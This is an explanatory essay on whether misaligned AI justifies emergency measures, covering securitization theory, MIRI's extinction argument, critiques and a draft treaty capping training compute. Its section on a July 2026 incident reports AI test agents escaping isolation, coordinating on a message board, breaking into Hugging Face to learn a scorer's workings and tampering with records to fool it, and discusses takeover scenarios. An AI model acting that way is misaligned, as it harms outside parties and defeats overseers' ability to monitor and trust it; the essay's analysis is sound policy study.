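# Extraordinary measures proposed against misaligned AI and the emergency reasoning behind them

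## What makes a measure extraordinary, and what does it mean to securitize a threat?

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators fear that people will lose the ability to correct or stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them want to go much further than existing regulation by attacking or seizing data centres, shutting down computing, blocking new AI models under emergency law, or requiring an off-switch on every advanced system. These proposals raise a political problem as well as the practical question of whether they would work, because governments normally may not bomb buildings, close businesses or ban products on the basis of a forecast. Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies breaking normal rules. They have debated how this happens since the late 1980s.

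### The technology and the four kinds of measure

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well on enormous quantities of text, code and other material. Inference is the later stage, when the finished model runs and produces outputs. Both stages need compute, meaning chips and time running on them. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs take more than 10²⁵ of them. The difference between the stages matters to anyone who wants to stop AI, because halting training prevents the creation of a more capable model but leaves existing models running. And since a finished model is a file that its holder can copy to other machines, closing one data centre may not stop it.

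Developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line, and training can reward something other than what they wanted. A model that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. This is a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or operators did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment need not lead to loss of control, since a misaligned model is defective but still under control if its operator can switch it off. An operator may also lose control of a system while the company that owns the servers keeps it. The most serious predictions concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

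Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" already appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The most violent proposals are for halts by force, in which sabotage, seizure or military attack stops a training run or destroys the chips behind it. This is preventive force when the danger is expected but not yet imminent. In a compute shutdown, a government orders data-centre operators, cloud companies or electricity suppliers to cut the machines off, which leaves the hardware intact. In licensing or blocking under emergency law, officials use powers meant for wars or other national emergencies to demand permission for a model or to forbid its release. They might do so by emergency order, a binding instruction that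 takes effect before any hearing or court review. Mandated off-switches, which the press and some bills call "kill switches", are duties on developers to keep the technical and organisational ability to stop a system.

A measure is extraordinary if it sets aside rules that would normally bind the actor, regardless of how severe it is. When a nuclear regulator closes an unsafe reactor under the terms of its licence, the step is drastic and costly but ordinary, because the rules allow it. When police search one office without the warrant they need, the measure is extraordinary, even though it is much smaller.

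### The Copenhagen account

The theory of securitization came out of a debate over what the word "security" should cover. In the 1980s many scholars wanted to extend it beyond military defence to poverty, the environment and human rights. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, thought this unwise. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he argued that the word still has its traditional associations, so calling pollution a security problem frames it in terms of threat and defence and gives the state a leading part in the response. Wæver treated security as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. A state official who calls something a security issue claims a special right to use any means needed to block the danger.

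Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a general framework in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the framework places an issue in one of three categories. The issue can be outside politics; it can be political, meaning governments debate it and spend money on it under the usual procedures; or it can be securitized, meaning those procedures no longer limit the response.

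Moving an issue from politics to security always involves the same elements. A securitizing actor, usually someone who is already influential, such as a minister or a military leader, names a referent object, which is the thing in danger and must have an accepted claim to survive. The classic referent object is the state, but it can also be a national economy, a religious community or an animal species. The actor then claims that the danger is existential and urgent. Wæver insists on a threat to survival, rather than just serious harm, because a threat to survival takes priority over everything else. If the state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, its other political questions no longer arise. The actor uses the claim to ask for extraordinary measures, and an audience then accepts or refuses.

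A claim that something is an existential threat is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts it. In May 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent scientists and company heads, asking that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" become a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories were the securitizing actors, humanity was the referent object and extinction was the threat. But the statement proposed no particular measure, and no body with power over AI granted one merely by reading it. The same is true of much blunter proposals, such as a writer's call for air strikes on data centres, which sets no rule aside unless a body such as a cabinet orders the strikes.

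The framework is a way to study how people come to accept a danger as existential, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments treat road deaths as a fact of life and have treated terrorism as an emergency since 2001. Someone who thinks misalignment could kill everyone and someone who finds the idea absurd can both use the framework, and they should describe the politics in the same way.

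The audience is the weakest part of the account. Buzan and colleagues wrote little about who it is or how an observer could tell that it had accepted anything. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) surveys two decades of attempts to fix this. One scholar proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. Another divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. The most useful fix here separates moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win public support for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and that vote let the government act. Balzacq and colleagues call a body in Parliament's position the "enabling audience". For an AI measure, it could be a legislature, a court, a head of government or an allied state,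 depending on whose consent the measure needs. Opinion polls and open letters can put pressure on that body but cannot replace its consent.

### Practice, risk and humanity

Thierry Balzacq argues that securitization need not take an issue out of normal politics. Balzacq defines it as an assemblage of practices in which an actor uses metaphors, policy tools, images and emotions until an audience sees the referent object as so vulnerable that it needs a tailored policy at once. Other scholars focus less on speech and more on databases, border checks and professional routines. Tugba Basaran, for example, studies airport waiting zones, which look like exceptional places but which governments often create through very ordinary laws. If Basaran is right, looking for a declared emergency is not enough to tell whether securitization has happened. A government could likewise gain sweeping control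 over data centres through building permits and electricity contracts, without anyone publicly warning of extinction.

A different objection concerns the kind of danger. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separated threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are the conditions that make harm possible. People who "riskify" an issue, as he calls it, ask for lasting precaution and better management, and he holds that this is a separate form of politics with its own advantages and dangers. Climate change is the standard case. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (*Security Dialogue*, 2012) examines why speakers describe the climate in apocalyptic language while governments respond with piecemeal, technocratic schemes. Apocalyptic talk is therefore poor evidence of securitization.

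*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a three-way comparison from research on climate policy. The table follows the paper's distinctions, with an AI example in the last row.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers claim | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
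| What they want | Defence against the threat | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What the claim justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |
| AI illustration | Cut the power to a system before it escapes | Test every model above a given size before release | Weigh the cost of testing against slower innovation |

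Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells label the middle column "risk-based securitization", but Corry would say it is not securitization at all. Corry's usage is clearer here because it reserves the word for cases in which somebody claims a right to break rules. But people can merge risk with security, and Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that emergency powers can then spread to dangers that are merely possible. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading towards global surveillance.

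Misalignment also strains the framework because the referent object is usually humanity, which has no parliament. The Copenhagen scholars had long held that securitization happens mostly among states and similar groups, which easily cast one another as threats, while audiences for anything larger are hard to find. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) added the idea of macrosecuritization, which frames a danger on a scale larger than any one state and gathers many smaller security claims under it. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, studied why such efforts on behalf of humanity keep failing. The abstract of his dissertation, in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, gives consensus or rivalry among the great powers as the deciding factor. On that view, a campaign to stop dangerous AI everywhere needs the United States and China to accept the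 claim, and it can fail however good the evidence is.

Hobson and Corry raise the problem of who speaks for humanity. Someone has to define humanity and choose how to protect it, and in practice that may be a powerful state or a small security elite whose own interests are then treated as everyone's.

The Copenhagen scholars' preferred long-range option is desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency mode and back into ordinary bargaining. Some critics reply that the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitize it to mobilise the resources it needs. People who fear misaligned ASI could make the same argument with more urgency, since they expect no second attempt.

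### What scholars have found about AI

Most research on the securitization of AI concerns rivalry between states. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 US texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, military themes made up 10.67% of the codes they assigned and regulation 3.34%. The report mentions China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military themes made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. Humanity appeared as the referent object mainly in texts by scientists, and those texts differed in what they asked for. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as a threat-based appeal. They class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists,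 as risk-based, because the participants warned of catastrophe but asked for international governance without extraordinary measures.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for government documents that already discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so a heavy security vocabulary was likely in their results. They documented securitizing moves by coding what speakers said, and did not measure whether anyone accepted those claims.

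In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which words occur near each other in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated between 2023 and 2025. "Safety" sat closest to "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the US texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. In all three, none of the five words most closely tied to "safety" refers to an AI system escaping control. It is doubtful that all three governments have securitized AI under the 1998 definition, although Guo and Zhang write as though they have. The procedures at the centre of their word networks are conformity assessments for European products and labels for AI-generated content in China, which are routine administration and better described as riskification.

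Where people do adopt the language of survival, it can work against measures aimed at misalignment by framing the danger as national, which undercuts attempts to frame it as a danger to everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security, and the article argues that once leadership in AI becomes a matter of national survival, regulation looks like surrender. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Sears to make the same complaint about Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" presented AI as a contest between the free world and China.

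The two framings do not always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US rule requiring AI companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. The motive is rivalry, but the rule would also keep dangerous models from spreading. In their darker example, a state that fears a rival's lead in AI might strike the rival's data centres first. The attack would be physically the same as a strike to stop a misaligned system, but the justification would be entirely different.

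*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, predicts that governments will find it easier to securitize secret state programmes than commercial products, because people put up little resistance to abstract claims of threat when they have no direct experience that contradicts them. If that is right, campaigners will find it harder to convince the public that the technology behind an assistant it uses every day is an existential threat.

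### A test in four questions

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a point that much of the debate skips. Many AI policies need no securitization. A duty to report large training runs and test results resembles what drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already accept. A regime in which a government or an international agency registers, monitors and controls every AI system above a certain capability would, they think, probably need securitization first. Four questions make it possible to draw that line measure by measure:

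1. Is misalignment presented as a threat to survival?
2. Does the measure set aside rules that normally bind?
3. Would the case for it stand without the survival claim?
4. Has the audience that matters accepted it?

The threat has to be misalignment. A government that attacks a data centre because it fears a rival's army may have securitized the rival, but not misaligned AI. Whether a measure breaks the rules depends on the law that bound the actor beforehand. A power that a legislature granted in advance and that courts can review departs less from that law than one an official improvises, though Basaran's example of airports is a reason to look at effects as well as legal form. Replacing extinction with a smaller harm, such as a long power cut or a hundred deaths, tests whether the measure still looks proportionate without the survival claim. A measure depends on securitization when it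 breaks a binding rule and can't be justified without that claim. The attempt counts as a securitization if the enabling audience accepts it, and otherwise as only a securitizing move.

The grounding of US flights on 11 September 2001 is a useful test case, though the threat was terrorism rather than misaligned AI. After hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon that morning, a manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered all aircraft over the country to land at the nearest airport. The commission that later investigated the attacks called the order unprecedented and reported that about 4,500 aircraft landed.

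Few government orders have stopped so much so quickly as the grounding of flights, yet it did not rest on a claim that the United States might cease to exist. Officials acted because they did not know how many more hijacked aircraft were in the air. Without notice or a hearing, airlines lost the freedom to fly, but Congress had long before given the head of the FAA power to issue immediate orders in a safety emergency, so legislators had foreseen this kind of exception. The case for the order holds even if national survival is not at stake, because a handful of hijacked airliners can kill thousands of people. The audience that mattered in the first hours was controllers and pilots, and they complied. Congress did not contest the order, and before the end of the month it voted money to cover the airlines' losses. By these answers, the grounding was drastic but did not depend on securitization.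 Defenders of the surveillance programmes and wars that followed, by contrast, relied heavily on the claim that terrorism threatened the nation's existence.

Commercial flights resumed on 13 September, and the grounding was much easier to justify because it was short. A few unaccounted-for aircraft could not have justified the FAA keeping the whole fleet on the ground for a year, and officials would have needed to make a much larger claim about the threat.

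## Why would misaligned AI justify emergency measures?

People who want governments to halt AI for years must claim a far greater danger than officials needed to justify their actions on 11 September. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, makes the starkest version of this claim. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argued the case for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument rests on five premises, about timing, goals, irreversibility, warning and the speed of lawmaking, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

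### The argument for urgency

*The Problem*, by MIRI, begins with timing. MIRI's staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human in three days. AI that helps with AI research could also speed up its own improvement. Go is a weak guide to the rest of the world, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won. MIRI partly concedes this, noting that real experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks.

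The next premise is that an ASI would probably have goals its developers did not intend. Training rewards behaviour, and many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now harms their health. MIRI also thinks nobody has solved the problem of choosing a good goal for an AI, or the more basic problem of getting any chosen goal into the system.

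An AI with an unintended goal could come into conflict with people even if that goal is not hostile. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual explanation to two theses of Nick Bostrom's. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. A system with a trivial aim could therefore compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to stop it.

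Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. MIRI argues that this method won't work for ASI because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Developers can test a system only in settings where it has no real chance of taking over, and a system that behaves well there may not do so when it has that chance. Much of the case for emergency measures rests on this premise, since even a modest chance of failure is more serious when nobody can recover from it.

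MIRI also expects little warning. A capable system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it could act decisively. Early systems that scheme would do so clumsily, which would lead observers to dismiss the problem. Even a clear warning might not help much, because one cautious company could stop while its competitors carried on, and a shutdown would do more economic damage as the economy came to depend more on AI.

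The last premise is that ordinary lawmaking is too slow. MIRI thinks a policy of "wait and see" is probably not survivable because nobody can predict the point of no return. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis makes the more general claim that at some level of technology, civilisation faces a high risk of destroying itself unless governments become much better at preventing dangerous acts. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Two exercises run in 2025 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, provide some direct evidence on speed. Participants faced a loss of control at a leading AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could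 do.

Short warning is a problem for emergency orders as well as for statutes. A president with six hours to act does not have time to find out where the relevant chips are. Accordingly, MIRI's main request is for governments to build an "off switch" in advance by tracking the hardware, confining advanced work to a few monitored sites and settling who gives the order. A legislature could pass most of that through ordinary procedure. The premise about speed is therefore a better argument for preparation than for improvised exceptions, unless one also believes that legislatures will not prepare in time.

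### When would a measure do more good than harm?

Even if every premise is plausible, an emergency measure can make things worse. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centres, for example, could start a nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the measure, *r* the share of that chance the measure removes, and *q* the chance that the measure itself causes an equally bad catastrophe. Ignoring lesser drawbacks, the measure helps only if the risk it removes, *r* × *p*, is greater than *q*.

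The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate any real measure. Each row assumes that *q* is 2%.

| Chance without the measure (*p*) | Share removed (*r*) | Risk removed | Risk added | Chance with the measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 2% | 11% | Worse |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 2% | 7% | Better |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% | Worse |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 2% | 83% | Better |

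Simple addition slightly overstates the totals, because the same civilisation cannot collapse twice, but the correction changes none of the results.

The size of the loss cancels out of the condition. If the loss is *L*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *r* × *p* × *L* and adds one of *q* × *L*, so a larger *L* increases both in the same proportion. Anyone who argues that extinction is so terrible that any measure is worth trying has left out *q*. The size of the loss does matter when weighed against lesser harms, such as the income a country loses during a shutdown. If *r* × *p* clearly exceeds *q*, preventing a large enough loss outweighs all of those harms.

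The table also shows why people who agree on the logic disagree about policy. If *p* is 90%, as MIRI estimates, a measure with a 2% chance of causing catastrophe is worthwhile if it removes a little over 2% of the danger. If *p* is 1%, the same measure isn't worthwhile even if it removes all of the danger. Estimates of *p* vary widely, and sometimes the same person gives different ones. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, who said that when advising governments he would give a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years. Hinton has also said that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%.

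Part of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that ASI arrives soon, an 80% chance that it then has dangerous unintended goals, and an 80% chance that the resulting failure is irreversible. The combined chance is about 51%, but it falls to 12.5% if each step is given 50%. These numbers are illustrative too, and MIRI would set each step much closer to certainty.

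*r* gets less attention in the debate, although MIRI's reasoning implies that it is small for many measures. MIRI says that oversight by the United States and a few close allies will not be enough, because an ASI is equally deadly whoever builds it. By that reasoning, closing one company's data centre removes little of the danger if a competitor is a few months behind. A delay reduces the total risk only if it lasts or if researchers use the time to solve the problem, and MIRI thinks a solution could take several generations of researchers.

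### The Hugging Face incident

Until July 2026, the evidence for misalignment came mostly from experiments and from minor misbehaviour in products. That month, AI systems being tested at OpenAI broke into another company.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own with software tools. OpenAI was running many of them in ExploitGym, a test in which models attack software through a specified flaw, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

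METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The agents' recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

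The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the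 models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, he soon also asked for the details to be released for others to study and for $100 million worth of compute for cyber defence.

A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. A calmer technical report, which OpenAI published the same day, attributed the behaviour to "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first supports a general change of course, while the second supports fixing the conditions that produced the behaviour.

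This was misalignment by any reasonable definition. The agents pursued something their operators did not intend, and most carried on although they could tell it was out of bounds. A few refused, including one that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". The incident was a much weaker case of loss of control, because OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model, once it understood what was happening. But for more than a week it had not known what its agents were doing, which is a serious failure of oversight. It also had to shut down one further version on 29 July, ten days after the alert that exposed the activity.

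The incident provides little direct evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents were working to pass a test, and METR found that they tampered with their records to fool the scorer rather than people. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

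Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still found the episode alarming. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes Cotra as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra worries that one more jump in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reads Cotra as saying that agents could probably do this within six months, which is a much narrower claim than a takeover in that time.

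The first warning signs appeared about six weeks before the attack, in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, engineers repaired the affected system, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this failure its headline.

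So there was warning, which counts against the idea that misaligned systems will always stay hidden until it is too late. But people with direct access to the evidence did not understand it in time, which supports MIRI's pessimism about institutions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A company or a regulator could make such monitoring routine without emergency powers. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The pause was voluntary and came after the damage, so it is poor evidence of what a company would do under competitive pressure and before any harm.

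### Doubts about the premises

The best-known alternative to MIRI's view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take years to adapt to new tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, rather than when developers train it. If so, society has many chances to intervene, and a halt to training targets the wrong stage.

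Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the assumption that intelligence leads to power. They argue that people can limit what a capable system does with audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions, much as they limit other machines and one another. They want governments to prioritise resilience over keeping the technology in a few hands, because restriction creates single points of failure and concentrates power.

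The Hugging Face incident counts against the claim about deployment, because a model that OpenAI never planned to release caused harm outside the company while it was still being tested. The Substack writer oliviahelens objects more broadly in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, since a new kind of danger can also arrive slowly. Both objections are sound, but they do not justify extraordinary measures, because the safeguards missing at OpenAI were monitoring and proper isolation, the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

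Hugging Face's response also supports the argument for resilience. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and did in hours what would usually take days. An emergency ban on downloadable models would have slowed the defenders in this incident, though it might deprive attackers of a tool in a future one.

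Other sceptics accept that models misbehave in laboratories but doubt that this tells us much about how they behave elsewhere. Some of OpenAI's evidence supports them. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. On this reading, OpenAI gave persistent hacking agents an impossible job with the safeguards off, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how an assistant that drafts letters would behave.

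However, the agents broke into real servers, and the behaviour did not begin with ExploitGym. OpenAI found that agents had probed their surroundings and left one another messages during earlier training. Some of this was rewarded and so reinforced, and the more serious forms became more common as training went on. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. The behaviour evidently carried over from training to an attack on a real company, but the incident provides no evidence of the lasting drive for power that MIRI predicts, which would be a much bigger step.

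A further difficulty is that MIRI finds little reassurance in good behaviour during tests, because a capable system could be pretending. If bad behaviour raises the estimate of danger and good behaviour never lowers it, no test can count against the claim of danger. MIRI replies that reassurance would have to come from a theory connecting how a system behaves in training with how it would behave once it had real power, and that nobody is close to having one. This answer is coherent, but it gives a government that has declared an emergency no observable sign that the emergency is over.

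People who take the danger seriously can also challenge the assumption of short warning. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's posting of *The Problem* thinks a takeover would look about three times less likely if people had three years to work with roughly human-level AI before it became superintelligent, since researchers could study systems close to the dangerous kind. The figure is a guess, but it shows how much the case for emergency action depends on how fast the last stage of development goes.

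Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether there will be an emergency moment. The standard picture is a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable ASI. Kasirzadeh also describes an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost trust gradually weaken a society. Eventually, a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

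On that path, nobody could say when emergency measures should begin, and each harm would look too small to justify them. Halting the next training run also would not stop the existing models from causing harm. The better response would be steady regulation of many separate harms, which is close to what Corry calls riskification.

A defender of emergency measures can reply that a society may face both slow decline and a sudden takeover, and that preparing for the first does nothing to stop the second. Kasirzadeh's path also ends with a triggering event, by which time people may have lost the ability to respond. MIRI similarly worries that economies could become too dependent on AI to switch it off. This is a good argument for acting early, but ordinary law can be used to act early against accumulating harms. Repeated use of emergency powers could also add to the erosion of trust and institutions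 that Kasirzadeh describes.

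## Who has proposed stopping AI training by force, and how would it work?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. His reply in TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite worldwide ban. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold, with no exceptions for their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

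Yudkowsky also wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his measures would probably cause. The headline is unfair, because accepting some risk of war is different from preferring it. But the objection is serious for anyone who puts the chance of extinction far below MIRI's 90%.

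In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that critics misquote him as calling for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres. He meant conventional missiles, which states would fire to protect a ban that was already working. He also rejects violence by individuals, on both moral and practical grounds. If someone wrecked one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed, and other researchers would soon make the discoveries its staff would have made. Stopping 5% of AI research would delay the same outcome only slightly. The proposal therefore depends on a ban that covers every country, and in 2023 Yudkowsky had not drafted one.

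### The draft agreement

People linked to MIRI have since written two draft agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose members also explain the reasoning behind it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 goes through the team's fifteen articles in order.

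Under Article I, signatories may not develop ASI or let anyone in their territory do so. Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the initial members of an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consensus. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and inspects sites day to day. Its director-general can change the main limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The two countries lead because neither can halt the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the delay might last a couple of years.

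Articles II and IV set the limits on training. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and an estimate of the computation, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body can pause the run if it sees something alarming. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training done after a model's initial run. In the book's draft, any new training of a model older than the treaty counts as post-training, which stops companies from improving today's models without limit.

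These ceilings are lower than what developers have already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap, and developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The agreement would forbid companies from training models this large again, though people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues argue for this caution because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable systems with the same amount.

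Articles V to VII control the hardware, which is easier to police than software because a few companies dominate its supply. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML alone makes the machines that TSMC needs. Signatories would move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into monitored facilities. The book's draft allows 120 days for the move and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the operator would have to switch it off.

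Under Articles VIII to X, governments would restrict research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered machines. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. In the book's draft, compliance checks could include interviews with AI researchers and monitoring of their jobs and whereabouts. Whistleblowers would be protected, and a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspect site.

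The remaining articles, apart from those on disputes and force, cover amendments, withdrawal and the testing of new models. A country must give a year's notice before leaving, and the book's draft requires it to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

No government has adopted either draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they list drawbacks that include lost benefits from AI, opportunities for authoritarian rule and the end of the US lead. MIRI imagines a gradual approach. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

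### What the cap means in chips and days

A FLOP limit has to be converted into chips and time to show what inspectors or pilots would have to find. The book's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. Real training wastes much of that while chips wait for data or for one another, so this estimate assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the rating. A thousand chips would then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

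| Number of chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (general ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
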